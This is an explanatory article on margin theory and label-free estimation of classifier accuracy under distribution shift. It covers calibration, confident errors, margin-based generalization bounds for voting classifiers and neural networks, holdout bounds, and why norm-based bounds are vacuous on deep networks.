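# Margin theory and the label-free monitoring of classifier accuracy under distribution shift

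## Estimating accuracy without labels, and what a margin is

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "diseased" or "no finding" for a chest X-ray, or "fraud" or "legitimate" for a card payment. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class and predicting the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Margin theory, a part of statistical learning theory, proves that under certain conditions a classifier with large margins on its labelled training data will make few mistakes on new data from the same source. Label-free monitoring means estimating how often a deployed classifier is wrong before anyone has supplied the correct answers. Margin theory is relevant to this problem because a deployed network already computes scores to make each prediction,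 and large gaps between scores seem to indicate that the predictions are right.

The correct labels for a model's predictions often arrive late or never. Fraud may come to light only after an investigation or a chargeback, and a loan default only months after the lending decision (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that takes over a model for reading MRI scans, acquires its own scans under a different protocol, and may have no expert annotations to test the model against. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, lists missing ground-truth data among the barriers that practitioners report. Tests run before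 deployment do not fill this gap. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on how others measure performance in real use, the FDA, the US device regulator, noted that many medical AI devices are evaluated with retrospective tests and static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing clinic.

Without labels, engineers commonly monitor the inputs and raise an alert when their distribution shifts, but this is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. Leest and colleagues note that a failed database join that wipes out a whole group of columns may do little harm, while a short delay in refreshing one other column may do a lot. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2024) add in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that such alerts can trigger unnecessary retraining. For these reasons, researchers are interested in estimating the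 error rate itself.

### The task

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give the standard set-up. The classifier is fixed; the aim is to find out how good it is, not to improve it. The operator has labelled data from the source, the distribution on which the developers trained and validated the model, and a batch of unlabelled inputs from the target, the distribution that the model meets in deployment. The unknown is the target error,

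$$\mathrm{err}_T = P_{(x,y)\sim T}\left[\hat y(x)\neq y\right],$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ its true class and $\hat y(x)$ the predicted class.

On the source the same quantity is easy to get. If 50 of 1,000 held-out labelled examples come out wrong, the source error is about 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. That figure describes the target only if the target resembles the source, and there are several ways in which it may not:

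- Under **covariate shift**, the inputs change in frequency while the probability of each label given the input, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. A model trained on younger patients meets older ones.
- Under **label shift**, the classes change in frequency while the inputs within each class, $P(x\mid y)$, stay the same. A disease is more common at the second hospital but produces the same symptoms.
- Under **concept shift**, $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes. A revised treatment protocol means that patients with the same record now have different outcomes.

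Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* and add that several of these changes usually happen together in healthcare.

An operator who sees the inputs change cannot tell from the inputs alone which kind of shift caused the change. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Suppose recorded listening falls. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave, but the risk of leaving at a given level of recorded activity stays the same. This is covariate shift. Alternatively, a failed join may have filled the activity counts with zeros, so that many users who look idle are as active as ever. The same recorded input then goes with a lower risk of leaving, which for the model amounts to concept shift.

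The researchers simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. They used importance weighting, which assumes covariate shift and reweights labelled source examples so that their inputs match the target's. The estimate was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. In the failed-join case, assuming that nothing had changed gave an error of only 0.09.

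Concept shift can also occur without changing the inputs. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example, in which a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs and every label flips while the images stay exactly the same. A previously perfect classifier would then always be wrong, and unlabelled images would not reveal the change. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions, target accuracy can be identified only if the source distribution and the target inputs together determine $P(y\mid x)$ on the target.

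### Logits and margins

A network's logits are the raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_k$ that it gives to the $k$ classes. For example, a three-class skin-lesion classifier might give an image logits of 3 for melanoma, 1 for an ordinary mole and 0 for a keratosis (a harmless scaly growth). It would then predict melanoma, the class with the largest logit.

The margin of a labelled example is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the others:

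$$m(x,y) = z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j .$$

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), a central paper on the subject, defines the margin this way, as does *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026), a recent study of how margins and confidence develop during training. The margin is 3 − 1 = 2 if the lesion is a melanoma, 1 − 3 = −2 if it is a mole, and 0 − 3 = −3 if it is a keratosis. Ties aside, the margin is negative exactly when the prediction is wrong.

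All three of those numbers require the diagnosis. What anyone can compute without it is the predicted margin, the highest logit minus the second highest:

$$\hat m(x) = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} .$$

Here it is 2, whatever the lesion turns out to be. It is never negative.

The two quantities have a simple relation. When the prediction is right, the true class has the top logit and its best rival has the second, so $m=\hat m$. When the prediction is wrong, the best rival of the true class is the class with the top logit, and the true class scores no better than second, so

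$$m = z_y - z_{(1)} \le z_{(2)} - z_{(1)} = -\hat m .$$

With only two classes, the true class must be first or second, so the inequality becomes an equality and $m$ is either $+\hat m$ or $-\hat m$. Unlabelled data then give the margin's absolute value, and the label would add only the sign. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that abstain when unsure, and it defines the margin as the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus that confidence when it is wrong. Its two-class confidence is half the predicted margin, so the margin it defines is half of $m$. With three or more classes, unlabelled data provide somewhat less information, since a wrong prediction can have a margin far below $-\hat m$, as in the keratosis example.

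A predicted margin can also be converted into a ratio of probabilities. Networks usually turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$. Dividing the top probability by the second cancels the sum and leaves $e^{\hat m}$, so a predicted margin of 2 means that the top class is about 7.4 times as probable as the runner-up. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), on deciding when to trust predictions of rare diseases, relies on the related fact that adding the same number to all of a case's logits doesn't change its predicted margin. Adding 10, for example, does raise the top logit by 10, which can reorder cases if an operator ranks them by top logit.

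Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the margins ten times larger. We can therefore judge whether a predicted margin of 4 is large or small only by comparing it with the scale of the network or with labelled examples. Normalised margins, which are divided by a measure of that scale, address this problem when margins are used in a bound.

### Calibration

Most of the literature uses "confidence" to mean a network's largest softmax probability, which is 0.84 for the lesion. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) gives the example that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct. Formally, $P(\text{correct}\mid \text{confidence}=s)=s$ for every value $s$. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute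 it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its size.

For two classes, confidence is an increasing function of the predicted margin, $1/(1+e^{-\hat m})$. For more classes, the remaining logits also affect confidence slightly. Logits of 3, 1 and 1 have the same predicted margin as logits of 3, 1 and 0, but give a confidence of 0.79 instead of 0.84.

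If a classifier were calibrated on the target distribution, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy, so an operator could estimate accuracy without labels. But without target labels, the operator can check calibration only on the source, and there is little evidence that it carries over to the target. Hekler and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on labelled validation data. On ordinary images, it cut the expected calibration error of one recent network, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. On heavily corrupted images, it increased the error of another, EVA, by 0.034 at the highest severity. An operator cannot rely on a correction in one fixed direction either, since the older networks in the study tended to be overconfident on source data and the newer ones underconfident. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we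 with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and found that models with better calibration under shift often had worse calibration on the source. So an operator cannot pick the model with the best source calibration and expect it to stay calibrated elsewhere.

### One histogram, two error rates

Suppose a two-class classifier processes 1,000 target inputs. Its predicted margin is 4 on 700 of them and 1 on the other 300. Here are two sets of true labels that the inputs might have:

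| Predicted margin | Inputs | Errors under labelling A | Errors under labelling B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 700 | 10 | 250 |
| 1 | 300 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 400 (40%) |

With labels, the two margin distributions differ. Labelling A puts 690 inputs at +4, 210 at +1, 90 at −1 and 10 at −4. Labelling B puts 450 at +4, 150 at +1, 150 at −1 and 250 at −4. Without labels, only the absolute values of the margins are known, and both labellings give the same histogram, with 700 inputs at 4 and 300 at 1. That histogram is also consistent with an error rate of 0% or 100%.

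If the classifier were calibrated on the target, its error could be estimated from the predicted margins alone. Predicted margins of 4 and 1 correspond to confidences of 98.2% and 73.1%, which average to 90.7% over the batch, for an estimated error of 9.3%. A calibrated classifier would have error rates of 1.8% in the first group and 26.9% in the second. Labelling A gives similar rates, 1.4% and 30%, while labelling B gives much higher ones, 35.7% and 50%. The estimate is 9.3% under both labellings because it depends only on the histogram. An operator who reports it is therefore assuming calibration on the target, which cannot be checked from the batch.

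Information about the labels has to come from somewhere other than the unlabelled margins. *Optimally Combining Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2015) bounds the error of a weighted vote among classifiers by combining a summary of what the labelled data show about the individual classifiers with the distribution of absolute margins over the unlabelled inputs.

### Low-margin inputs and confident errors

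Choose a threshold $\theta>0$ and call a wrong prediction a confident error if its predicted margin is at or above $\theta$. Every error either is a confident error or has a predicted margin below $\theta$. The errors below the threshold cannot outnumber the inputs below the threshold, so

$$\mathrm{err}_T \;\le\; P_T\left[\hat m(x)<\theta\right] \;+\; P_T\left[\hat y(x)\neq y \text{ and } \hat m(x)\ge\theta\right].$$

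The first term is the share of low-margin inputs, which the operator can count. The second is the rate of confident errors, which depends on the missing labels.

With $\theta=2$ in the example, the first term is 30% under either labelling. The second is 1% under A and 25% under B, so the bounds are 31% and 55%, against true errors of 10% and 40%. The slack consists of low-margin inputs that the classifier got right, 210 of them under A and 150 under B. Raising the threshold increases the first term and reduces the second. Above 4, every input counts as low-margin and the bound is a useless 100%. At 1 or below, the first term is zero and the second is the whole error rate, which is what the operator is trying to estimate.

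In selective classification, a system acts only on predictions above a threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among these accepted predictions. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes the accepted mistakes as "silent" failures. Multiplying selective risk by the share of inputs above the threshold gives the rate of confident errors. Under labelling B, selective risk is 35.7% and 70% of inputs are above the threshold, so the rate of confident errors is 25%.

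Jones and colleagues split five datasets of images and text into groups and found that the group on which each classifier did worst had a disproportionate number of confident errors. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise hair colour, accuracy on the worst group fell as the confidence threshold rose, so high confidence in that group was a sign of error. Their chest X-ray example suggests how this happens. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier can come to rely on the tube and then fail on patients who have the fluid but have not yet been treated.

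A shift that brings in more such patients raises the rate of confident errors without necessarily lowering any predicted margins. As an invented example, suppose the classifier makes confident errors on 30% of untreated patients and 1% of everyone else. If untreated patients go from 2% of the inputs to 20%, the rate of confident errors rises from 1.6% to 6.8%.

Every method that draws a conclusion about target error from unlabelled margins has to control that second term by an assumption, whether about calibration, the kind of shift, or where the inputs lie relative to the boundary between classes. The simplest assumption is that the rate of confident errors is the same on target data as on source data. An operator who measured 1% confident errors on labelled source data and counts 30% low-margin inputs in the new batch would report a target error of at most 31%. This bound holds under labelling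 A but fails under labelling B, where the error is 40%.

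## What a margin bound proves and what it needs

Margin theory also sets a threshold, but on the margins of labelled training examples, and its conclusion concerns new data from the source. Write $\mathrm{err}_S$ for the source error and $\gamma$ for a threshold on the true margin, so that $\theta$ can go on meaning a threshold on the predicted margin. With $n$ training examples, a typical margin bound looks like this:

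$$\mathrm{err}_S \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{\#\{i : m(x_i,y_i)\le\gamma\}}{n}}_{\text{low-margin share}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{C}{\gamma\sqrt n}}_{\text{complexity term}}$$

It holds with high probability over the random draw of the training sample. $C$ measures how flexible the set of possible classifiers is.

The bound includes a complexity term because training selects a classifier that does well on the training examples. A network that has memorised its training set makes no errors on it, however it performs elsewhere. The usual remedy is uniform convergence, which means proving that the training figure is close to the true figure for all classifiers in a set at once. The guarantee then holds whichever of them training selects, but it becomes looser as the set becomes richer.

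With a higher threshold $\gamma$, more training examples count as low-margin, but the complexity term shrinks. For example, suppose $C/\sqrt n$ is 0.2, and that 3% of training margins are at most 1, 8% are at most 4 and 30% are at most 10. The bound is then 23% at $\gamma=1$, 13% at $\gamma=4$ and 32% at $\gamma=10$. Most of these theorems hold for all thresholds simultaneously, so one can choose $\gamma$ after seeing the training margins and report the 13% bound.

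### The ramp loss

Proofs that bound the error rate use margins because the error count can jump when the logits barely change. Two networks whose logits differ by a millionth can disagree about an input near the boundary, so similar logits do not guarantee similar error rates. A proof that works directly with errors therefore has to count the patterns of labels that the networks can produce on the training inputs. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky point out in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* that this approach cannot work for standard networks, because they can fit every possible labelling of a training set and by that count are no simpler than the collection of all functions.

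The ramp loss replaces the jump with a slope. In the notation that Lyu, Wang and Zhou (2018), in *Improving Generalization of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Margin Distribution*, use for it, an example with margin $m$ has the loss

$$\ell_\gamma(m)=\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{m}{\gamma}\right)\right).$$

The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one with a margin of at least $\gamma$, and it falls linearly as the margin rises from 0 to $\gamma$. At $\gamma=4$, the skin lesion with logits 3, 1 and 0 has a loss of 0.5 if it is a melanoma, since its margin is then 2, and a loss of 1 if it is anything else.

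The average ramp loss lies between the error rate and the share of examples with margin at most $\gamma$. So a proof can bound the training ramp loss from above by the low-margin share on the training set, then use the training ramp loss to bound the ramp loss on new data, which in turn bounds the error rate there.

The ramp loss has a slope of at most $1/\gamma$, which makes it possible to extend the bound to new data. If no logit moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the margin moves by at most $2\varepsilon$ and the ramp loss by at most $2\varepsilon/\gamma$. With $\gamma=4$, changing every logit by up to 0.1 changes the loss by at most 0.05. A finite collection of networks can therefore represent the whole set, as long as every network in the set has outputs close to those of some network in the collection. A larger $\gamma$ permits a coarser approximation, which needs fewer networks. This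 measure of complexity is scale-sensitive, meaning that it depends on how much the outputs can vary relative to $\gamma$, so networks with small weights count as simpler than networks with large ones.

### The 1998 bound for voting classifiers

Margin bounds became prominent through a puzzle about AdaBoost. This algorithm trains simple classifiers one after another, concentrating each on the examples that the earlier ones handled badly, and combines them in a weighted vote. In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund and colleagues ran AdaBoost with decision trees on a dataset of letters. After five trees, the training error was zero and the test error was 8.4%. After 1,000 trees, the test error had fallen to 3.1%, although the combined classifier had more than two million decision nodes and should have overfitted, judging by its size alone.

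The training margins had kept changing in the meantime. The margin of a vote is the total weight of the votes for the correct label minus the total weight for the incorrect label with the most support. If the weights sum to one, the margin lies between −1 and 1. The share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from 7.7% after five trees to zero after 100.

For two classes and a finite set $H$ of base classifiers, Schapire and colleagues proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every weighted vote and every $\gamma>0$ satisfy

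$$\mathrm{err}_S \;\le\; \hat p_\gamma + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n\,\ln|H|}{\gamma^2 n}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$ and $c$ is a constant. The number of trees in the vote does not appear, which is why the bound can stay flat or fall while the vote grows.

To get a feel for the size of the complexity term, set $c$ to 1 and take 1,000 base classifiers, a threshold of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$. With 10,000 examples the term is

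$$\sqrt{\frac{9.21\times 6.91}{0.01\times 10{,}000}+0.0003}\approx 0.80,$$

so even a vote with no low-margin training examples gets a guarantee of only 80% error. With one million examples the term is about 0.10. Enlarging the base set costs little, since a million base classifiers instead of a thousand would raise 0.10 only to 0.14. Halving the threshold to 0.05 would double it.

For large samples, Schapire and colleagues derive a leading factor of $\sqrt 2$ rather than 1. This raises 0.80 to 1.13, a vacuous bound, and 0.10 to 0.14. They call their bounds "very loose" and say that the bounds start to be meaningful only with tens of thousands of examples. They present the theory as a qualitative explanation of the learning curves.

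The proof approximates the full weighted vote by an equal vote among $N$ base classifiers, each drawn at random with probability equal to its weight. On any one input, the chance that the two votes differ by more than $\gamma/2$ falls exponentially in $\gamma^2N$. There are at most $|H|^N$ such $N$-classifier votes, few enough for one bound to cover them all. A larger $N$ reduces the approximation error but adds more votes to cover, and $N\approx \ln n/\gamma^2$ balances the two. With $n=10{,}000$ examples, $N$ is about 920 at $\gamma=0.1$ but only 37 at $\gamma=0.5$, so a classifier with large margins is close to a much simpler one.

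### What "tight" means in the 2025 results

In 1999, Leo Breiman showed that the square root can be removed from the complexity term when every training example has a margin of at least $\gamma$. With the constant again at 1, this reduces the term for one million examples from about 0.10 to 0.01. Schapire and colleagues report that when Breiman and others altered AdaBoost's votes to maximise the smallest training margin, as his bound suggests, test error rose more often than not. In one case it rose although the margin of every training example had increased. In 2013, Gao and Zhou proved a bound that interpolates between the 1998 bound and Breiman's. It allows some low-margin examples, which makes it less sensitive to outliers.

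*Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues, 2019) gave the first limits on how far margin bounds can be improved. Part of the argument uses a distribution that puts most of the probability on one input and spreads the rest thinly over many others, with labels chosen at random. A training sample will miss a good share of the rare inputs, and no algorithm can do better than guess on those. The number of rare inputs cannot be much more than $\ln|H|/\gamma^2$, because otherwise no vote could reach margin $\gamma$ on nearly all of the sample. In the running example this limit is about 690 inputs, and the unavoidable error is proportional to $690/n$.

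An upper bound that matches a refined version of this limit came from Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*. Leaving out the small terms that depend on $\delta$, it is

$$\mathrm{err}_S \;\le\; \hat p_\gamma + c\left(\sqrt{\hat p_\gamma\,\frac{\ln(e/\hat p_\gamma)\,\ln|H|}{\gamma^2 n}}+\frac{\ln\!\left(\gamma^2n/\ln|H|\right)\ln|H|}{\gamma^2 n}\right).$$

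If 5% of a million training examples have a margin of 0.1 or less, the complexity term is about 0.017 with both constants set to 1, compared with 0.10 for the 1998 formula. Neither constant is actually 1, so these figures only compare the formulas and can't be used as guarantees.

A halfspace classifier divides the input space with a flat boundary and predicts one class on each side. Larsen and Schalburg (2025) settled this case as well in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*. They take inputs of length at most 1 and a weight vector of length 1, so the margin is the signed distance to the boundary. Their bound has nearly the same form, but it lacks the factor $\ln|H|$ and does not depend on the number of input dimensions. For votes over infinite base sets, such as trees that split on continuous features, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025) nearly settled the question in *Improved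 Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, leaving a gap of slowly growing logarithmic factors.

"Tight" here means that the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor over nearly the whole range of sample sizes, thresholds and low-margin shares. The lower bound describes a worst case. For each such combination there is some distribution on which, with a fixed positive probability, some classifier does about as badly as the bound allows. A particular classifier on ordinary data may do far better, as AdaBoost did in the 1998 experiments. The 2025 results rule out a theorem that uses only these same quantities and improves on the bound by more than a constant factor for every distribution. A sharper bound for a given classifier requires other information about it or its data.

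### The spectrally normalised bound for networks

A network's margins, unlike those of a vote, have no fixed scale, so any margin bound for networks has to account for scale. The 2017 theorem of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky takes a measure of how much the weights can amplify an input and divides it by the margin threshold.

The network has $L$ layers. Layer $i$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix $A_i$ and then applies a fixed nonlinearity $\sigma_i$, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $\sigma_i$ must map zero to zero and be $\rho_i$-Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by a factor of at most $\rho_i$. One also fixes a reference matrix $M_i$ for each layer before seeing the data. Now draw $n$ labelled examples independently from any distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold $\gamma>0$ and every choice of weight matrices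 $A=(A_1,\dots,A_L)$ satisfy

$$\mathrm{err}_S \;\le\; \hat p_\gamma + \widetilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\,R_A}{\gamma\, n}\,\ln W+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where the spectral complexity $R_A$ combines two numbers for each layer, $s_i$ and $b_i$:

$$R_A=\big(\rho_1 s_1\cdots\rho_L s_L\big)\left[\left(\frac{b_1}{s_1}\right)^{2/3}+\cdots+\left(\frac{b_L}{s_L}\right)^{2/3}\right]^{3/2}.$$

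The symbol $\widetilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The other ingredients are as follows:

- $s_i=\|A_i\|_\sigma$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The product over layers, with the $\rho_i$, limits how much the whole network can magnify a change in its input. For ReLU layers, $\rho_i=1$.
- $b_i=\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}$ measures how far the layer's weights are from the reference. One takes the length of each unit's vector of incoming weights, after subtracting the reference, and adds up these lengths. For a plain network the reference can be zero. For a residual network, whose layers make small changes to what they receive, the identity matrix is a better choice.
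- Dividing that distance by the spectral norm removes the layer's overall scale when the reference is zero. The powers 2/3 and 3/2 come from the way the proof shares out approximation error among the layers.
- $\|X\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. If every input has length $B$, it equals $B\sqrt n$, so the complexity term falls as $1/\sqrt n$ for fixed weights and threshold.
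- $W$ is the largest width of the network, counting the input dimension. It enters only through its logarithm.

If all layers have spectral norm $s$ and distance $b$ from the reference, and every $\rho_i$ is 1, the formula simplifies to $R_A=L^{3/2}\,b\,s^{L-1}$. Three layers with $s=2$ and $b=20$ give about 416. If the references are zero, multiplying the last layer by ten multiplies both $R_A$ and the margins by ten. If we also multiply $\gamma$ by ten, the bound does not change, as we would want for two networks that make identical predictions.

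### How the proof works

The goal is to find a cover, which is a finite set of networks such that, on the training inputs, every network allowed by the norms has outputs close to those of some network in the set. The argument has three steps.

1. Cover one layer. The outputs of a layer before the nonlinearity are a weighted sum of simple pieces, each of which carries one input coordinate to one unit with a plus or minus sign. As in the voting proof, one draws $k$ pieces at random according to their weights and averages them. The squared error falls as $1/k$, so some average of modest length comes within any desired distance of the true output. Counting the possible averages gives the size of the cover.
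2. Pass the cover through the network. An approximation error made in one layer grows in later layers by at most their spectral norms and Lipschitz constants. The proof allots each layer an error budget so that the total stays below $\varepsilon$. The cover for the network is as large as the product of the layers' covers, so the logarithms add. The logarithm of the total comes to at most $\|X\|_2^2R_A^2\ln(2W^2)/\varepsilon^2$, with the norm limits in place of the norms.
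3. Turn the cover into an error bound. Because the ramp loss moves at most $2/\gamma$ times as fast as the logits, a cover of the outputs is also a cover of the losses. A standard integral combines covers at all scales into a bound on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses can line up with random plus and minus signs on the training examples. Uniform convergence then gives the bound for fixed limits on the norms. To cover all networks and thresholds, the proof repeats this over a grid of limits and divides $\delta$ among the cells.

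Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky show that the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks restricted only by the product of their spectral norms grows at least in proportion to that product, so a different proof could not remove it from a bound on this complexity. Their lower bound does not include the second factor of $R_A$, so a better theorem might still reduce that factor.

### AlexNet with true and random labels

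The same researchers then tested whether the quantity in the bound tracks how well real networks generalise. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using plain stochastic gradient descent and no regularisation. One run used the true labels of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and another used random labels on the same photographs. Networks can fit both, but fitting random labels doesn't help them classify new images.

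The raw margin distributions of the two trained networks looked similar. After each margin was divided by $R_A\|X\|_2/n$, the distributions separated clearly, and the network trained on random labels had the smaller normalised margins. The raw logit gaps therefore did not show that this network had learned nothing useful, but the difference appeared once the margins were adjusted for the scale of the weights.

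Normalised margins also ordered the datasets mostly sensibly. Margins for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which many methods reach about 1% test error, were much larger than those for CIFAR-10. Randomising the MNIST labels made its margins smaller than the CIFAR-10 margins and slightly smaller than those for randomly labelled CIFAR-10. The ordering was less convincing for CIFAR-100, a separate set of similar photographs in 100 classes, which appeared about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, though the researchers note that its test error was indeed large.

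During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but the normalised margin distributions converged. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made little visible difference to margins or test error. In a separate check, adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed the predicted label for 5.86% of the 100 lowest-margin images and 0.04% of high-margin ones, so low-margin inputs are at least more fragile under small random noise.

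These comparisons support the normalisation, but not the numerical value of the bound. For fixed norm limits, the explicit version of the theorem has a factor of 72 and an additional $\ln n$ in the complexity term, and it was used in the original paper to compare margin distributions rather than to quote an error rate. Lyu and colleagues object that the product of spectral norms dominates the bound in practice. Their alternative depends on how noise travels through the layers and, through a factor $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$, on the ratio $\lambda$ of the margins' standard deviation to their mean. They show that it follows the generalisation gap during training, but only after rescaling it to the same range.

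Work on the complexity term continues. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still starts from a margin loss and a spectral complexity, while *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) replaces fixed norm limits with spectral quantities evaluated after training. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example where its bound is exponentially smaller than a spectral-norm bound, but notes that the example does not show how close either bound is to the actual generalization gap.

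### What goes into the bound

Evaluating the 2017 bound requires the labeled training inputs, the weight matrices, and a reason to believe that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. A hospital that takes over another institution's MRI model may have none of these. Even the developer's training examples may not be independent, for instance when 10,000 scans come from 500 patients.

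The formula doesn't use any deployment inputs, so the bound is the same whether the hospital feeds in scans from its old machine or a new one. The bound is a guarantee for the training distribution. It applies to a deployment batch only if the batch comes from that distribution too, and whether it does is what the operator wanted to find out.

The theorem does not justify replacing $\hat p_\gamma$ with the share of low predicted margins in a batch of new inputs, because it uses true margins, which are strongly negative for confident errors. Under labelling B in the earlier example, 40% of the predictions are wrong, but only 30% of the predicted margins are at or below 2.

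### Comparison with a labelled holdout

For source error, there is a simpler guarantee. Set aside $h$ labelled examples, train without them and count the mistakes. Since the classifier was fixed before it met these examples, each one is like a toss of the same biased coin, and there is no set of classifiers to account for. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, states the result: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

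$$\mathrm{err}_S\;\le\;\widehat{\mathrm{err}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2h}},$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}$ is the observed error rate. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. This holds for a network of any size and with any weights. Langford recommends computing the limit from the exact binomial distribution, which is tighter when errors are rare. For 500 mistakes in 10,000, it gives an upper limit of about 5.4% instead of 6.2%.

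By comparison, the 1998 voting bound in the running example has a complexity term of 80 points at 10,000 training examples, even with its constant set to 1. Reducing that term to 1.2 points would take about 84 million training examples, and the low-margin share would still be added to it.

Holding out labelled examples leaves fewer for training, which matters when there are few to begin with. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) examined this trade-off with samples of around 30 examples. PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover classifiers with some randomness in their parameters, can use every example for both training and the guarantee. Yet on simple one-dimensional tasks, the tightest holdout bounds gave better guarantees, even when the PAC-Bayes bounds were numerically optimised for tightness. A developer with a large labelled dataset has even less reason to rely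 on a training-set bound for a guarantee. Margin theory does, however, offer an explanation of why some networks generalise.

Langford describes independent draws from a single distribution as the only unverifiable assumption in his framework. A shift breaks this assumption, so neither a margin bound nor a holdout from the old MRI machine guarantees accuracy on the new one. The holdout does, however, let the operator estimate the rate of confident errors on the source, which the margin bound does not separate out. This rate is also a proportion of independent examples, so the same formula applies. If the threshold $\theta$ is chosen in advance and 100 of 10,000 holdout examples are confident errors, their true rate on the source is at most 2.2% with 95% confidence.

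## Why the bounds fail on modern networks

On deep networks trained in the usual way, margin bounds on the error are often far above 100%, which is too loose to serve as a guarantee. A loose bound could still be useful if it rose and fell with the true error, but some margin bounds rise as the training set grows while the error falls. Both problems occur even when new inputs come from the source distribution.

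### Products of layer norms

The 2017 bound multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers, as if each layer stretched an approximation error by the largest possible factor. Real networks rarely do this, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most. The overestimate compounds with depth. Extending the earlier three-layer example to ten layers raises the spectral complexity from 416 to about 324,000. At the same margin threshold, the ten-layer network would need about 600,000 times as many training examples to get the same complexity term.

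Some older bounds are worse because they instead multiply Frobenius norms (each the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) consider $L$ layers that each have spectral norm 1 and stretch $r$ directions equally. Such a bound then needs on the order of $r^L$ examples, or ten billion for ten layers with $r=10$.

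In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) tested a 2023 margin bound of this norm-based family, by Galanti and colleagues, on two trained networks. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the bound on the error was $3.14\times10^{8}$ per cent, while the test error was 0.50%. For ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10, the bound was $3.80\times10^{21}$ per cent and the test error was 5.84%. With the weights and threshold held fixed, this bound falls as one over the square root of the sample size, so lowering the MNIST bound to 100% would take roughly $10^{13}$ times as much data. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) list the 2017 bound among those that are vacuous even for relatively small networks.

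*Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) notes that most norm-based results still depend on a product of norms. Two recent alternatives rely on rank. In one, Ledent and colleagues keep the margin loss but show that a network with $L$ layers of width $W$ and weight matrices of rank $r$ needs on the order of $WrL^2$ examples. For five layers of width 1,024 and rank 10, that is 256,000 examples, more than four times the size of the MNIST training set.

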